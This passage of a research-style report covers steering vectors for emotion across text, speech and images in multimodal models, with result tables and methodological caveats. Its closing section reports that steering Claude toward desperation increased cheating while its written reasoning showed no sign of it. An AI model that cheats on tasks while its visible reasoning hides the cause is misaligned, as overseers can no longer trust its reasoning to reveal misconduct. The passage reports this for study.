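| CosyVoice2 | No control | 0.197 | 9.2% | 4.22 |
| CosyVoice2 | Written instruction | 0.436 | 4.0% | 4.23 |
| CosyVoice2 | Steering | 0.504 | 8.7% | 4.40 |
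| IndexTTS2 | No control | 0.318 | 5.1% | 4.17 |
| IndexTTS2 | Built-in emotion setting | 0.667 | 5.8% | 4.05 |
| IndexTTS2 | Steering | 0.681 | 6.6% | 4.21 |

Steering worked slightly better than each system's own emotion control, but in CosyVoice2 the written instruction produced far fewer word errors. Adding a moderate steering vector to an instruction also lowered CosyVoice2's naturalness rating from 3.88 to 2.18 in a test with mixed emotions.

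Between 10 and 13 listeners rated how natural the voice sounded, but not whether it expressed the right emotion. The emotion scores came from the emotion2vec classifier, as they did for Moshi, so a flaw in that classifier could affect both studies.

The vectors in both studies came from speech, so neither study shows that the same vector can control both text and voice. Qwen2.5-Omni would allow a direct test, because its Talker receives both the Thinker's internal vectors and the text the Thinker writes. Researchers could add a sadness vector derived from written stories to the Thinker while forcing it to write "the keys are on the table". If the voice then sounded sadder than it did with a random vector, a vector derived from text would have controlled speech without changing the words.

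### One vector for text and pictures

Unified multimodal models generate pictures as well as text. Zeng and colleagues tested three, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which produce both token by token with the same weights. Emotion was one of the eight concepts they studied, but only as a contrast between happy and sad.

The researchers built the text vector by averaging the difference in activations over 100 pairs of sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". For the picture vector, they edited 100 images to make the same person look happy in one version and sad in the other. They added each vector while the models wrote or drew from neutral prompts. Gemini 3.7 Flash compared each steered output with the unsteered one, without being told which was which, and chose the happier or sadder of the two. Its choices agreed moderately well with those of human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.62,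 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The team averaged the success rate over a range of steering strengths and computed

recovery = score of the transferred vector / score of the vector from the output's own modality

A recovery of 1 means the transferred vector worked as well as the native one. The table shows averages over the three models and three groups of layers.

| Concept | Text vector on pictures | Picture vector on text |
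|---|---|---|
| Emotion (happy or sad) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Average of all eight concepts | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Emotion transferred almost completely in both directions. Recovery for left and right was near zero, which is a rough control because it suggests that the judge did not give high scores to just any disturbance.

Recovery can also be high because the native vector is weak. At the middle layers, picture vectors steered pictures with an average score of 0.83 in UniAR, 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. A text vector could match the two lower scores without having much effect. The researchers also tested transferred vectors on pictures over a wider range of strengths, which in UniAR went up to 15 instead of 10. A recovery of 0.95 therefore does not mean that the two vectors have similar effects at the same strength.

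Happy and sad differ mainly in valence, which also transferred best in the probe tests. A vector that only made pictures more or less pleasant could therefore pass this test. Testing pairs such as angry and afraid would show whether a text vector can also control which unpleasant emotion a picture expresses.

In UniAR's middle layers, the happy–sad vectors from text and pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.47. But the average happy picture was more than ten times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. As in the toy model of the modality gap, text and picture representations lie far apart, but the direction from sad to happy is partly the same in both.

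### Does transfer work from pictures to text?

Zeng and colleagues report that Wang and Li (2026), in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?*, found that text vectors transferred well to generated pictures, but picture vectors transferred to text with limited success.

One possible reason for the limited transfer is that the main model, BAGEL, uses different components to generate text and pictures, according to *Quantifying the Gap* (2026). A vector from one component may therefore have no comparable effect in the other. But Wang and Li also found limited transfer in models that generate both text and pictures token by token, so BAGEL's design cannot be the whole explanation.

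The methods also differed. Wang and Li built even their picture vectors from short text inputs, while Zeng and colleagues used edited images. Wang and Li also measured answers to questions with a fixed set of responses, which can miss small effects. In UniAR, for example, a camera-angle vector built from pictures changed the probabilities of the next word but never changed which word was most likely, so a question with fixed answers would record no effect.

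*The Narrow Gate* suggests another explanation. It reports that models trained from scratch to generate both text and pictures tend to pass visual information to text through a single token after the picture. But Zeng and colleagues added picture vectors directly at the text positions, so the vectors did not have to pass through that token.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zeng and colleagues also found weaker transfer from pictures to text on average, with the largest gaps for age and size. They found no difference between the two directions for emotion, and they do not mention in their summary whether Wang and Li tested emotion, so the studies may not conflict on emotion.

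### One control for several outputs

Even a fully shared vector would need a separate strength for each kind of output. UniAR tested strengths up to 100 for text, but only up to 15 for text vectors applied to pictures, because outputs broke down near the top of each range. The effect on text peaked at a strength of about 40, well above the level at which pictures broke down. At that strength, the text was only about three-quarters as fluent as normal.

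Shared representations can also carry mistakes from one kind of output to another. Zeng and colleagues built a vector from the difference between English and French sentences. When they used it to steer UniAR's pictures, the buildings became more ornate and the people looked more feminine, although the sentence pairs differed only in language. An emotion vector could have similar side effects. If the calm characters in a set of stories were mostly old, a calm vector built from those stories might make the people in pictures older, and a developer who checked only the written output could miss this.

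Changes can also fail to carry over from text to images. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, researchers used text alone to change facts that unified models knew, such as the color of apples. In models that keep language and vision largely separate, most of the change did not carry over to the images. Asking the model to reason in words before drawing nearly tripled image accuracy in the worst-affected models. These edits concerned facts, so emotion vectors may behave differently, but developers should not assume that correcting the text also corrects the images.

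### Calm speech and calm behavior

Suppressing an emotion in a model's output may leave its other effects in place. The vectors in *CoCoEmo* changed a system's speaking style but not its words, so a voice can sound calm while the words remain angry. In Claude, steering towards desperation increased cheating even when the written reasoning showed no sign of desperation. Removing only the visible signs of emotion might let such cheating continue with less warning.

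In a model like Qwen2.5-Omni, the effect would depend partly on where the developer adds the vector. A calm vector in the Talker would change only the voice, which may be all that a customer-service line needs. In the Thinker, it could also change the words and the decisions behind them. It might reduce cheating, but it could also distort the model's answers, as the joy vector did with the angry picture. A developer who wants less cheating should measure cheating directly, because the voice could become calmer or the wording gentler without any change in the model's decisions.
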